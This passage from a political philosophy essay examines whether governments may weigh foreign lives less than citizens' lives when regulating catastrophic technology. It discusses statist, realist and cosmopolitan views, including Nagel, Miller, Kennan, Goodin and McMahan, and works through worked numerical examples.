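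However, people also do good together across borders. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to eradicate smallpox, and a Russian vaccinator may have done more for an American child than most Americans did. Hurka's defenders can reply that partiality comes in degrees, and that compatriots have usually done far more good together. This seems right, but the tie between any two of the 340 million people in the running example is still fairly weak, because they have mostly helped one another by paying taxes.

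Even close ties justify only some kinds of favoritism. Two sisters who have run a bakery together for thirty years may leave each other everything in their wills and nothing to their customers. But they may not sell customers bread they suspect is contaminated, even to save the business for each other.

### Is there justice outside the state?

On Nagel's view, socioeconomic justice exists only between people who share a state, so without a world state there is no global socioeconomic justice, and outsiders can claim only humanitarian treatment. Cohen and Sabel (2006) challenge this in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (Latin for "no justice outside the state?"). They call Nagel's position strong statism and distinguish it from weak statism, the view that full equality may require a state but some duties beyond humanitarian aid do not.

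The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes and enforces rules for trade between countries. Governments join it voluntarily, but a small country that depends on exports can't realistically stay out. Cohen and Sabel think that bodies with this much power must take some account of the interests of the people their rules affect. In their view, these bodies needn't make everyone's income equal, but they must do more than keep people from starving.

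Nagel responds that organisations such as the WTO get their authority from bargains between states and don't rule in the name of individuals around the world. That may show that the WTO has no duty to pursue economic equality, but it could still owe a Bangladeshi weaver more than humanitarian concern. Cohen and Sabel argue that Nagel has no good reason to rule out duties between these two.

The regulator in the running example is a national body, so Cohen and Sabel's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But the regulator sets the level of danger for 7.86 billion outsiders, who have even less chance of opting out than a small exporter has of leaving the WTO. If such power creates a duty to take people's interests into account, the regulator has that duty to these outsiders. The duty would rule out a w of 0, because multiplying a person's death by zero takes no account of it, but it wouldn't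 settle whether w should be 0.3 or 1.

### Owing citizens more and owing foreigners less

None of these writers argues for ignoring outsiders. Nagel comes closest to stating the minimum a state owes them. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), he writes that a state can justify its immigration and trade rules to foreigners simply by saying that these "do not violate their prepolitical human rights". People have prepolitical rights whether or not they share a state, and if any right is prepolitical, the right not to be killed must be.

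| Writer | What outsiders can still claim |
|---|---|
| Nagel | Relief from extreme suffering and respect for their basic rights |
| Blake | Help with absolute deprivation, though not with being poorer than others |
| Klosko | He leaves this open, but notes a common view that the rich must ensure the physical survival of the global poor |
| Sangiovanni | Some duties of justice, less demanding than those between members of one state |
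| Miller | Respect for their human rights, with violations of those rights ranking among the gravest wrongs |
| Hurka | Some concern, since he describes partiality as caring more about one's own, not as caring only about them |
| Cohen and Sabel | Some account of their interests from powerful rule-makers, beyond humanitarian aid |

A defender of discounting could accept the whole table and still say that citizens come first. She might argue that if a government owes its citizens more, it owes foreigners less by comparison, and that w measures only this relative weight, so counting a citizen twice is the same as counting a foreigner at half.

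Giving citizens extra weight and discounting foreigners lead to the same choice when a government must save one or the other, but not when it decides how much to spend on making everyone safer. If the government starts with a weight of 1 for every death and doubles it for citizens because of a special obligation, the running example gives 2 × 34,000 + 786,000, or 854,000 weighted deaths. If it instead keeps citizens at 1 and cuts foreigners to 0.5, the total is 34,000 + 0.5 × 786,000, or 427,000. A citizen counts for twice as much as a foreigner in both cases, but the government should be willing to pay twice as much for safety in the first. It should then be slightly stricter than a cosmopolitan government, which weights all deaths equally and counts 820,000.

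The statist grounds are all reasons to do more for citizens, so taken at face value they lead to 854,000. To reach 427,000, a statist has to claim that the weight governments now give a citizen's death already includes something extra for membership, and that the basic weight of any person's death is lower.

This claim is coherent, but ordinary safety law counts against it. A tourist contributes almost nothing to the country he visits, shares none of its history, and can't vote or claim a pension there. Yet no decent government would let hotels fit weaker fire doors on the floors where they put foreigners. Protection from being killed doesn't seem to depend on membership. The tourist might earn this protection by placing himself under the country's laws, but that wouldn't explain why a factory may not poison people across a border river.

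Statists have a better argument about the cost of safety rules. The revenue lost to these rules might have paid for schools and clinics that citizens owe one another as a matter of justice. A government that must weigh those losses especially heavily may tolerate more danger than a cosmopolitan would. The strength of this argument depends on whether the government, by tolerating the company, is only declining to rescue foreigners or is helping to endanger them. If it is only declining to rescue them, its duties at home are a serious reason to limit the rescue. As Klosko notes, Rawls required people to help others only when they can do so "without excessive risk or loss" to themselves. Domestic duties are a much weaker excuse for helping to endanger foreigners, since people must normally meet their special obligations with what is rightfully theirs. For example, a father can't save money for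 his daughter's schooling by dumping solvent in the river.

A general duty of rescue alone doesn't resolve the difficulty for statists. *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* describes a duty that nearly everyone accepts, to save people from serious danger at little sacrifice to oneself, and traces it to the direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim. Regulators never meet the foreigners they might save, so if this account is right, those foreigners' strongest claim on the host government comes from the duty not to harm them. A statist who wants to deny them full protection must then explain why laws, taxes or memories shared among compatriots would weaken that duty.

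### Vernon's limit on favouring one's own

If duties come only from shared membership, it is hard to explain why we owe outsiders anything. Richard Vernon, whose book *Cosmopolitan Regard* (2010) is the subject of Lecce's paper, tries to derive our duties to members and outsiders from one source. States protect their members from violence and poverty, but they also make them vulnerable in new ways by policing them, taxing them, and binding them to the decisions of majorities they can't easily escape. Vernon thinks that people who take part in arrangements that expose others to harm have a special reason to prevent that harm. Citizens expose one another in this way every day, so on his view they owe one another special protection.

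The premise is that everyone's life matters, so the permission to form an exclusive group must be open to all. A group may give its members special advantages as long as outsiders are "free to do the same" for their own members. Vernon calls this the iteration proviso. It carries a duty not to damage other groups' efforts to build their own societies, and a duty to aid them when they are not free to do so.

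Vernon's reason for favouring compatriots counts against discounting foreign lives when the danger crosses borders. A country that hosts a potentially catastrophic technology makes foreigners vulnerable as well as its own people. By his reasoning, those who take part in that arrangement have a special reason to protect them from it. The proviso also seems to fail, because a foreign government that can't inspect the laboratory or withdraw its licence isn't as free as the host government to protect its people from the danger.

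Lecce thinks the proviso is either too weak or too strong. If leaving others free means only that we don't stop them from forming a society, the proviso permits many injustices. If it means that they must have a real chance of doing as well as we do, the proviso rules out almost every kind of partiality, since rich countries in many ways make it harder for poor ones to compete. Vernon needs an independent account of which harms count, and Lecce doubts that he can get one from just the premise that everyone's life matters.

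The problem is less serious for mass death than for trade, because any plausible list of harms will include killing a tenth of a country's people. But it remains, because on the weaker reading the host violates the proviso only if it actually damages other societies, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the disaster never happens. Vernon would still have to say whether people have been left free when a neighbour puts them in danger but they come to no harm.

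## The realist case that states owe outsiders nothing

Even the least demanding statists hold that foreigners have some claim on a government. In 416 BC, Athenian envoys told the people of Melos, a small island, that they had no claim on Athens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, which draws on the Greek historian Thucydides, the Athenians offered the Melians a choice between surrender and destruction and asked them not to talk about justice. They said justice matters only between parties under equal compulsion, and otherwise the stronger takes what it can. In effect, Athens set w, the weight given to outsiders' lives, at 0. The Melians chose to fight, and Athens destroyed them.

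Modern realists seldom say outright that states owe outsiders nothing. Three different claims are called realism, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the others. Some realists say only that states don't in fact act morally. Others say that morality doesn't apply between states, because no common power governs them. A third group says that officials are trustees who may not sacrifice their people's interests for anyone else.

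### How states behave

Shortly before the war with Sparta, Athenian speakers claimed that considerations of right had never stopped anyone from using superior strength to gain more. In 1939 the British historian E. H. Carr gave a subtler version. He argued that governments often talk about justice but call just whatever suits their interests, and that powers satisfied with the world as it is preach peace because peace protects what they have. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, the American diplomat George Kennan (1985) gave the example of the United States, which condemned and sanctioned the Soviet Union for its action in Afghanistan but had hardly reacted to China's apparently no less drastic action in Tibet.

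Governments' past behavior helps us predict what they will do, but it is little evidence of what they should do. If most drivers speed past a school, the children's lives are worth no less. Past behavior would matter more if governments could not act differently, but they can, for example by refusing to license a company.

States have also behaved better than the Athenians claimed. Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist after the Second World War, wrote in 1948 that nations recognise a moral obligation not to inflict death and suffering, even when the national interest might seem to justify it. Scheuerman quotes this passage in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists* and adds that Morgenthau feared total war was destroying this restraint.

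The factual claim does contain some good practical advice. *In Defense of Realism*, by the political scientist David Hendrickson, says that realists distrust ethical systems that demand too much sacrifice, which Montesquieu thought "convince everybody, but change nobody". A diplomat drafting a safety treaty should therefore look for terms that selfish governments will keep, even if she believes that w is 1.

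### Justice without a common power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave realism its best-known argument. He imagined people living without a government, a condition he called the state of nature. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, and nobody can count on anyone else to keep a promise. Striking first is then reasonable, and a man who keeps the rules while others break them becomes their prey. Hobbes concluded that there is no justice or injustice until a sovereign can enforce the rules. He wrote little about relations between states, but he thought states were in much the same condition, and many realists have inferred that justice doesn't apply to states either.

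In *Escepticismo moral en las relaciones internacionales*, a 1986 lecture on moral scepticism about international relations, the philosopher Marshall Cohen objects that moral relations hold even in a state of nature, and that the world of states isn't a state of nature.

To see the force of his first objection, suppose two sailors wash up on an island that no state governs, and one kills the other in his sleep for his shoes. He has committed murder, even though there are no police or courts. A Hobbesian can answer that the killer might have feared for his own life, and in some versions of the story that would be a good answer. But then the fear excuses him, and the lack of police matters only because it makes the fear reasonable. If the sleeping man had two broken arms, the killer would have no reason to fear him and therefore no excuse.

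Charles Beitz developed the second objection. He argued that states would be in Hobbes's state of nature only if they were roughly equal in power, could run their internal affairs independently of one another, and had no reason to expect each other to keep rules without a superior to enforce them. These conditions don't hold. Luxembourg can't destroy the United States, and countries trade food and fuel every day and mostly honour their agreements. Morgenthau shared Hobbes's low opinion of human nature but, according to Scheuerman, rejected the comparison with a state of nature and thought states had scrupulously observed international law in most cases for four centuries.

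Even if Hobbes's argument were sound, it wouldn't apply to most of the people in the running example. Nearly all the 7.86 billion foreigners live in countries too weak to prey on the host, and requiring one company to run safety tests would not make those countries stronger.

A catastrophic technology also creates a difficulty within Hobbes's theory. He never proposed that states submit to a world sovereign, because people can live fairly safely inside hostile states as long as no war breaks out. *Contract Theory and Morality in International Relations* (1994), a doctoral dissertation, describes a dilemma for his followers. Either Hobbes's laws of nature don't apply between states, or they do, in which case states don't give people adequate security and it is rational to work towards a world government. The second option fits badly with much of what he wrote. But a technology that can kill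 a tenth of every population in peacetime makes it much harder to say that people are safe inside their own states, so a Hobbesian has a strong reason to want a common power over it.

David Hume took a milder view, which might support a w between 0 and 1. He thought ordinary moral rules bind princes too, but with less force, because states need one another less than individuals do. Cohen objects that Hume ties justice too closely to conventions that the parties find useful, since an arrangement can benefit both sides and still be unfair to one. Hume's reasoning also suggests a higher weight here, because people in every country now depend on the host's restraint for their lives.

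### Officials as trustees

Kennan bases his argument on the government's role as a representative, not on anarchy. "Government is an agent, not a principal", he writes, and its main obligation is to the interests of the society it represents, which he lists as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people. A lawyer may not sacrifice her client's case to her own conscience, and Kennan thinks the same is true of a government. The argument is persuasive about aid. Most of us would say that a pension manager did wrong if she sent the pensioners' savings to flood victims, however badly the victims needed the money.

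But a trustee has only the powers that the people she acts for could give her. The pensioners have no right to burn down a rival firm's warehouse to raise the value of their shares, so the manager may not do it for them. Cohen says the trustee argument is no more persuasive than the claim that a company president owes it to his partners to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, if it is profitable, or that a Mafia gunman owes his employers a murder. Realists would need to explain why a statesman is different, and Cohen finds that they almost never do.

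Kennan offers the start of an explanation when he says that a nation's basic needs have "no moral quality" because a state cannot exist without meeting them. That is plausible for defence against an invasion, but a country can exist without the profits of one dangerous company. He also says that a government deserves moral reproach if it denies other countries' security needs the legitimacy it claims for its own.

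The trustee argument therefore limits what a government may give to foreigners, but it doesn't permit the government to harm them. Its force in the running example depends on whether a government that leaves the company alone is declining to help foreigners or helping to endanger them. A trustee may give money away if the beneficiaries tell her to, and voters can likewise authorise their government to give to foreigners, though there are limits to what voters can authorise.

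Kennan himself would probably have held the host responsible. He wrote mainly to stop Americans from lecturing other governments about conduct Americans could not change, and he argued that a government without the power to compel change is not responsible for its absence. For practical reasons, he wanted to keep "the power to act" clearly tied to the consequences of acting or not acting. Only the host has that power over the company. Kennan also thought that moral limits apply most clearly to a government's own conduct, and that some of the strongest are prohibitions, like those in the Ten Commandments.

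### Who holds the strongest view

Hendrickson wrote his defence of realism in reply to the philosopher Michael Walzer, whose book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) opens by attacking it. Hendrickson complains that critics treat realism as a kind of moral atheism when "self-proclaimed realists rarely say this". He describes realism as a general disposition to expect conflict to continue, doubt the noble motives that leaders profess and put great value on prudence. He himself thinks that outside states had a duty to relieve the suffering in Somalia in the early 1990s if the burden on them was acceptable, which is incompatible with setting w at 0.

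He is defending his own side, but Scheuerman, who addresses cosmopolitans, says much the same about the realists of the mid-twentieth century, though he thinks the critics' description fits many of their present-day successors. Morgenthau is a harder case than either suggests. Cohen quotes him as saying that the national interest should be the statesman's only guiding star, which is difficult to square with an obligation not to inflict death. *The Political Ethics of International Relations* (Hoffmann 1988) offers a way to reconcile the two, which is that Morgenthau assumed a correctly defined national interest would itself be moral and would lead to moderation. If so, his definition already included moral limits, and he can't be cited in support of pursuing the national interest without them.

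The nineteenth-century German historian Heinrich von Treitschke probably comes closest to the strongest view. He held that a state's supreme moral duty was to increase its own power, and that treaties bound it only while they were expedient. A more recent candidate is the political theorist Felix Oppenheim. In Hoffmann's summary, Oppenheim treated foreign policy as a search for the best means to goals that states can't avoid pursuing, with no place for moral principles. Machiavelli is a less convincing candidate than his reputation suggests, because he recommended evil acts without denying that they were evil.

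Treitschke's view gives a Dane no reason to accept that German power matters more than his life. Hoffmann similarly criticises the sociologist Max Weber for limiting a statesman's moral concern to his own nation without any grounds for ranking one nation's goals above another's. A realist who replies that he isn't ranking them, and that Danish officials should put Denmark first, has given each government a reason to favour its own people. Statists make the same claim, and the realist still needs an argument for giving foreigners no weight at all.

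### When survival is at stake

Hendrickson says the distinctive claim of realism is that leaders may do whatever is necessary to save the state when its independence or survival is in danger. Treitschke mocked the statesman who warms his hands at the smoking ruins of his country and comforts himself that he never lied. Cohen has no sympathy for that statesman either, but he points out that ordinary morality already permits some lies and some killing in self-defence.

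The host government might use this argument to justify leaving its company alone. It could say that if it imposes safety tests, a hostile rival will get the technology first and conquer the country. This is the best realist reply to a demand for regulation, since a conquered state can protect nobody. But it requires evidence that the rival is close behind, that the technology would let it conquer the host, and that the tests would make the host lose its lead. If the tests would only cost money, the host's survival is not at stake. Hendrickson admits that states tend to blur the difference between security and survival, and that abuses are built into the doctrine. Hoffmann reports Arnold Wolfers's argument that statesmen who plead necessity always have choices.

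Even a sound plea of necessity would not show that w is 0, because a government needs an excuse for endangering foreigners only if doing so would otherwise be wrong. As Hendrickson argues, permitting states to set aside moral restraints only in extreme situations implies that those restraints are obligatory in normal ones.

### What national interest alone recommends

Suppose the strongest form of realism is nevertheless correct. The host then ignores 786,000 expected deaths abroad, but it still has 34,000 at home to prevent, which may justify a good deal of regulation. Kennan thought that two dangers of his own time, a major war between industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment, deserved priority on grounds of national interest "quite aside from morality". Nothing the Soviet Union could do short of nuclear war, he argued, would be as bad for Americans. (He also thought it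 close to sacrilege to stake the planet on the comforts and rivalries of one generation.)

Foreign deaths would also harm the host indirectly, through lost customers, suppliers and allies. If the average foreign death did citizens one hundredth as much harm as a death at home, the total would rise by 7,860, to 41,860. The formula is the same as for a w of 0.01, but here the 0.01 measures how useful foreigners are to the host, so an engineer who makes parts for the host's factories would count for more than a subsistence farmer.

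Fear of retaliation gives the host little extra reason for caution if the retaliation comes only after the disaster. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that foreign governments respond to the disaster by attacking the host and killing another 10 million of its citizens. Since the disaster has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, this adds 2,000 expected deaths to the 34,000. Foreign governments would do better to punish the host for the risk before anything goes wrong, for example with a trade embargo that lasts until the company accepts inspectors. An embargo would hurt the host from the first day. But only powerful countries can make such threats, so a government motivated by fear of retaliation will protect foreigners according to how much harm their countries can do to it. The Melians warned Athens that everyone benefits from justice in the long run. Athens lost the war some years later, but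 not because of what it did to Melos.

National interest can also support a treaty. In the earlier example, 24 countries each host a dangerous company. A government that sets w at 0 won't stop its own company alone, because that would save 34,000 citizens at a loss equivalent to 100,000 deaths. But it should sign a treaty under which all 24 companies stop, since each country would then avoid 816,000 expected deaths for the same loss.

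Each country would do better still if it cheated while the others complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking an agreement that benefits them all. A cheating government would save the 100,000 and accept 34,000 expected deaths from its own company. But if the others found out and restarted their companies, it would face the full 816,000. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it ends the treaty is below about 1 in 12. With decent inspections, selfish governments might well comply.

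The argument for a treaty weakens when fewer countries have such companies. If only two of the 24 have one, a treaty between them spares each 68,000 expected deaths, which is less than the 100,000 it costs. Two governments guided only by national interest would refuse to sign, although the treaty would prevent more than 1.6 million expected deaths worldwide. With three such countries, the treaty spares each 102,000 and is barely worthwhile. So reciprocity gives the least protection when only a few countries have the technology, which is roughly the situation with frontier AI.

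The other 22 countries could pay the two hosts to stop. Each host needs an extra benefit equal in value to preventing 32,000 deaths to make the treaty worthwhile, and the 22 would together avoid about 1.5 million deaths, so a deal could easily leave every country better off. A realist government should take the money. It would be like a man who charges the family downstream for not tipping solvent into their water, and who would tip it in if they couldn't pay.

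### A danger that falls only abroad

Suppose that the technology endangers only foreigners. The company is developing a fungus that might escape and destroy a crop that billions of people abroad depend on but the host's people neither grow nor eat. The expected toll is 786,000 deaths abroad and none at home. With w at 0, the weighted total is zero, so a slightly cheaper product is reason enough to let the company continue. If the victims are also poor, weak and unimportant to the host's trade, the government has no retaliation to fear and nothing to gain from a bargain. Hendrickson says that when one foreign state attacks another, the decisive question for a realist is whether the aggression will touch us, and the fungus would not touch the host's people.

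A government could also create such a case by protecting its own people. In the original example, suppose the danger is an engineered virus, and vaccinating every citizen would cost less than testing the company's work for safety. A government that considered only the national interest would buy the vaccine and skip the tests. This would prevent the 34,000 expected deaths at home but not the 786,000 abroad. Even a government with a w of 0.1 would count those foreign deaths as equal to 78,600 at home, more than twice the 34,000 prevented, and would still have a strong reason to require the tests.

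In a related case, Walzer thinks the leaders of a neutral country may stay out of a foreign war without counting every human life equally, because they have no right to sacrifice their own people's lives. But he adds that while a neutral state may let others die in their own quarrels, it can't let them die on its behalf. The people who would starve because of the fungus have no quarrel with anyone, and they would die so that the host could have a cheaper product. A realist may feel that the government should restrain the company anyway. If his reason is that those people would die, he has given up the claim that w is 0.

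## Is the duty not to kill weaker toward foreigners?

A realist who would restrain the company because its fungus might starve people abroad has accepted a duty not to harm foreigners. Most statists accept this duty too, including those who think their government owes outsiders no aid. An argument in four steps tries to show that the duty is enough to require the regulation of catastrophic technology:

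1. A state may not kill outsiders merely to benefit its own members.
2. Exposing outsiders to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them in a similar way.
3. A state that permits private developers to create such a risk shares in imposing it.
4. So even a statist who rejects duties to aid foreigners must support regulating the developers.

A statist can accept this argument without thinking that foreigners count as much as citizens in general, and without sending them any money. It should therefore appeal to those Rajczi calls Minimalists, who deny positive duties to poor foreigners but accept negative ones. Philosophers disagree about whether a risk wrongs someone who comes to no harm, and about whether permitting a risk amounts to imposing it. But these disputes hardly matter if a state may kill foreigners to benefit its own people.

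The word "merely" in the first step leaves room for killing in self-defence. The step also doesn't require the duty not to kill to be as strict toward foreigners as toward citizens. Suppose a state needed an extremely good reason to kill a citizen but only a very good one to kill a foreigner. The duty toward foreigners would be weaker, but making a product cheaper might still fall far short of justifying a foreigner's death. An opponent therefore has to show that the duty toward foreigners is weak enough for ordinary benefits to outweigh it.

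### The coastguard and the swimmer

Suppose a coastguard boat can reach only one of two wrecks in time. One citizen is clinging to the first and two foreigners to the second. A cosmopolitan would normally send the boat to the foreigners. Many statists would let the crew save the citizen, because citizens set up the coastguard to look after one another. In effect, these statists allow the crew to give each foreign life less than half the weight of a citizen's.

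Now suppose the boat is racing towards two drowning citizens, and a foreigner is swimming in the only channel that leads to them. The crew has no time to go round him, so it must either carry on and kill him or stop and let the citizens drown. Weighing the deaths favours carrying on whatever the value of w, because two citizens would live and the foreigner's death would count as one death at most. Yet hardly anyone thinks the crew may run him down. Even people who would let the crew save one citizen and leave two foreigners to drown would object.

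These two cases suggest that killing is harder to justify than failing to save, but they don't show whether the duty not to kill is weaker toward foreigners, because the crew may not run down a citizen either. To test that, we have to keep the killing the same and change only the swimmer's nationality. Suppose the crew is about to stop for a man it takes to be a citizen, and then hears over the radio that he is foreign. It's hard to believe that this gives the crew any reason to carry on. Miller says in *And Who is My Neighbour?* that it would be monstrous to ask whether a drowning child is British before jumping into a pond to save her. It seems worse to ask the same question about a man one is about to run over.

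Strict utilitarianism doesn't support a weaker duty toward foreigners either. A strict utilitarian might tell the crew to carry on, since one death is better than two, but would give the same advice whatever the swimmer's nationality.

Most non-utilitarians would still let the crew kill one swimmer to save enough others, perhaps a ferry with a thousand passengers. A defender of discounting could say that the number needed is lower when the swimmer is foreign, perhaps 500 instead of 1,000. This position is coherent, and our intuitions about such strange cases are too vague to refute it. But it only lowers the number of citizens' lives a government must save to justify killing a foreigner, and in the running example the host's citizens would mostly get money, or a product a year earlier.

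### Miller's four duties

Miller allows considerable favouritism in giving help. Davis (2021) reports in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that Miller thinks if two students urgently need to get to hospital and he can drive only one, he should take the one from his own college. Davis finds this implausible. But Miller is much stricter about killing. If a runaway trolley were heading for a compatriot, he would not switch it to a track where it would hit a foreigner. In a passage Davis quotes, Miller writes that morality in such cases seems to require "strict impartiality at least as far as nationality is concerned".

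The difference arises because Miller divides the duty to respect human rights into four duties, which vary greatly in how far they give way to the claims of compatriots. The examples in the last column apply his division to the host government.

| Duty | Priority for compatriots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not to violate anyone's basic rights | None, even if a violation would bring compatriots large benefits | Not releasing a lethal virus from a state laboratory |
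| To provide the resources that people's rights require | A state may give its own members' interests more weight | Sending vaccine abroad |
| To protect people from violations by others | A state may give its own members' interests more weight | Stopping a foreign gang from poisoning a foreign city |
| To help people when those responsible for them have failed to | Strong, since social justice at home normally comes first | Feeding survivors whose own government has abandoned them |

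The running example does not fit neatly into any one row. Miller allows no discount if a government that licenses the company is itself violating foreigners' rights, but he lets it favour its own citizens to some extent if it is only failing to protect foreigners from somebody else. His theory therefore fully supports the first step of the argument, but a defender of discounting can still use it by denying the third. Even then, the government couldn't set w at 0, because giving its citizens' interests more weight does not entitle it to ignore foreigners' interests.

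In his essay on neighbours, Miller says that our duties to people simply as human beings are mainly negative, but they forbid more than killing and injuring. They also forbid taking other people's natural resources, forcing them into one-sided trade and destroying the environment they live on. This last duty would cover the fungus, even though it never touches a human body. Miller thinks the world would look very different if governments took "cause no harm" seriously. He also thinks that people who break these duties must repair the damage, though nobody could repair a disaster as large as the one in the running example.

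The cosmopolitan Thomas Pogge disagrees with Miller about global inequality but agrees with him here. Pogge claims that partiality towards compatriots does not weaken our duties not to harm other people. For example, a mother may spend every evening coaching her son for a race, but she may not trip the other runners.

### Harms a state may permit only at home

Goodin argues that states must in some ways treat foreigners better than their own citizens. His evidence is the law, which he takes as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. A government may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory even if citizens downstream suffer, but it may not dam a river that crosses a border if foreigners downstream would suffer. It may let a factory emit fumes that damage its citizens' health or property, but not fumes that do similar damage in the next country.

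Of Goodin's examples, nuclear power is the closest to catastrophic risk. When he wrote in 1988, the American Price-Anderson Act capped a reactor operator's liability at $560 million. Goodin says that if the Fermi reactor at Detroit had partly melted down and spread pollution into Canada, international law would not have recognised the cap when fixing damages for Canadians. Congress could decide for Americans, but not for Canadians, that they would bear part of the danger for the sake of nuclear power.

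Other examples concern what a state can demand. Britain may requisition a British ship lying in Dutch waters, but not a Dutch ship lying in British waters, except in an extreme emergency. A state may tax its citizens' income when they live abroad, but not the foreign income of foreigners who live there. It may also conscript its own citizens, but under the long-standing international rule it may not conscript foreigners, even if they live in the country. (Goodin notes that the United States has conscripted permanent residents.)

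Like a conscript, a foreigner whom a private laboratory endangers has to accept a risk of death for the host country's benefit. If the host may not draft a Canadian to help defend it, it would be odd if the host could expose the same Canadian to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to make its products cheaper.

Goodin grants that citizens come first in many other respects. A government must protect them from attack, even abroad, and provide them with a minimum of basic necessities. Without a treaty, it has no legal duty to do either for foreigners in other countries. So most of the advantages he lists for citizens are forms of help or protection, while foreigners have the advantage when a state's actions would harm them or make demands on them. Miller makes roughly the same distinction.

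Neither the rights of states nor the interests of governments convincingly explains why it is wrong to poison people across a border. If the fumes drifted over an island that belonged to no state, the islanders would have just as much reason to complain. These legal rules may still have come about to protect states, in which case the Netherlands has a right that its ships and rivers be left alone, and Dutch citizens benefit only indirectly. Or, as a realist would say, governments may have agreed to the rules because it suited them.

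A better explanation is that citizens have some control over what happens to them. A woman who lives downwind of the factory can vote against the minister who allowed it, and the factory's taxes may pay for her children's school. Her neighbour across the border has no vote and doesn't benefit from those taxes. The government therefore has less right to expose the neighbour to danger, and nearly everyone the company endangers is in the neighbour's position. This doesn't make a foreigner's life worth more than a citizen's, and no decent government would let a factory kill its own citizens for profit either.

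### The argument from war

States at war kill foreigners to protect their own people, and most of us think this is sometimes right. Davis lists several philosophers who believe a nation at war may give its own citizens' lives more weight than those of enemy citizens. One is Seth Lazar, who wrote *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013). Associative duties are special obligations, such as a soldier's duty to protect the people he shares his life with.

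One argument from these duties starts with just wars, in which armies still kill some people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. If the duty not to kill them always outweighed the soldiers' duties to their own people, nobody could justly fight. Most people aren't pacifists, so they should accept that special obligations sometimes outweigh the duty not to kill. A critic can reply that an impartial observer might also approve of such a war if surrender would lead to even more innocent deaths, so special obligations aren't needed to justify it. But the critic would have to condemn any defensive war that killed slightly more innocent foreigners than the citizens it saved, which many people would find hard to accept.

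Davis describes a case from Thomas Hurka in which an attacker is about to kill someone, and a third person can stop him only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks a stranger may not throw it, but the intended victim's father may, even if it kills more than one bystander, as long as he isn't aiming at them. Hurka concludes that a nation may likewise show some preference for its own civilians over enemy civilians whom it will kill as a side effect. If he is right, Pogge's rule has exceptions. The company's victims would also die as a side effect, so a defender of discounting could try to use the same reasoning.

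It isn't obvious that the father may throw the grenade. Many of us would forgive him, but that doesn't mean we think he has a right to do it. If he does, a police officer who arrives as he is pulling the pin should let him go ahead, and the bystander's family should accept that he did nothing wrong. It seems more natural to say that the officer should stop him if she can, and that a court should be lenient with him if she can't. A ministry could hardly ask for the same leniency, since it has months to decide and its officials are not watching their own daughters die.

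David Lefkowitz raises another doubt by replacing the daughter with a compatriot, since the question is what compatriots may do for each other. He thinks it would be wrong to throw a grenade that killed even one foreigner in order to save one compatriot. Cécile Fabre imagines that André can save his own life only by killing his attacker, Carl, in a way that also kills either Bernard, a compatriot, or Werner, an innocent German. Fabre says that, as a matter of justice, André may not give Bernard's life more weight just because Bernard is a compatriot, even to break a tie.

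### When nationality is relevant

Davis grants that we may not favour compatriots in cases like these, but he denies that anything follows about war. He thinks some relationships justify partiality only in matters that belong to the relationship. He borrows an example from Sarah Stroud about a cellist in a quintet. Another member might be permitted to buy her a new bow with money that would otherwise go to famine relief, because the quintet needs her to play, but would have no such reason to pay her other bills. Parents may favour their children in many more matters, since almost everything in a child's life is their concern.

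Davis thinks compatriots are more like the members of a quintet. He imagines a plane crash on a remote island, where survivors of many nationalities need the same scarce supplies. Two of them are compatriots, but this gives neither a reason to favour the other, because their country has nothing to do with their situation. Then a ship from their country's navy arrives with room for only some of the survivors. Davis expects many people to agree that the crew has reason to take their compatriots first. He doesn't think the crew of a fishing boat from that country would have the same reason, because the boat, unlike the navy, isn't an institution the compatriots share.

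Outsiders can also make nationality relevant. If terrorists attack a beach resort because its guests come from a particular country, Davis thinks those guests acquire a reason to help one another first. War often combines this kind of targeting with a threat to a people's shared institutions. He concludes that partiality between compatriots applies in war, but not when two of them meet by chance.

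This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that cases about private individuals settle what states may do. But it has an awkward consequence in a case Davis discusses, where an aggressor is about to take away a compatriot's lifesaving medical device and you can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. Davis thinks it matters whether the device was privately owned or came from a national health service. It is hard to see how the bystanders' right to live could depend on who supplied the device. Davis answers that war is a far larger change of context, so his conclusion about war holds even if we reject what he says about the device.

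Davis also admits that he has shown only that national partiality applies in war, not that it is strong enough to justify breaking serious negative duties. That limit matters in the running example because a national regulator is a shared institution, like a navy, so on his account its officials may well have some reason to put citizens first. But his naval crew is only deciding whom to rescue. The coastguard in the earlier case is also a shared institution, and its duty to look after citizens doesn't entitle it to run down the swimmer. The running example also lacks the other features of war, since the company's technology would kill people of every nationality and nobody is attacking the host's citizens for being citizens.

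In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan gives an account of morality that fits these judgements. He thinks moral reasons come from at least two sources, neither of which reduces to the other. One is an impartial core of morality, which requires us to respect everyone's worth, whatever our relationship to them. Another is our relationships, which add reasons that compete with the impartial ones for our attention, time and resources. He calls it "implausibly extreme" to hold that people may do anything to outsiders to advance their own nation's interests.

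On McMahan's account, partiality needn't imply that some people are worth more than others. A mother who feeds her own son first can believe that the boy next door matters just as much, and a government could say the same about foreigners. But this defence works better for withholding aid than for killing. The mother has less reason to feed the boy next door because he isn't her son. Her duty not to kill him never depended on such a relationship, so the lack of one doesn't weaken it.

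Two further points in McMahan's essay make a discount harder to defend. He thinks every kind of special relationship is different, so what a father may do for his daughter is weak evidence of what a nation may do for its members. Like Singer, he also denies that strong feeling is enough to justify partiality, so a government can't justify a low w just by pointing out that its voters care less about foreigners.

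Still, McMahan expects the two kinds of reasons to conflict and regards reconciling them as a central task of moral and political philosophy. His framework does not rule out a special obligation outweighing the duty not to kill when the danger to compatriots is grave enough.

### Defence and gain

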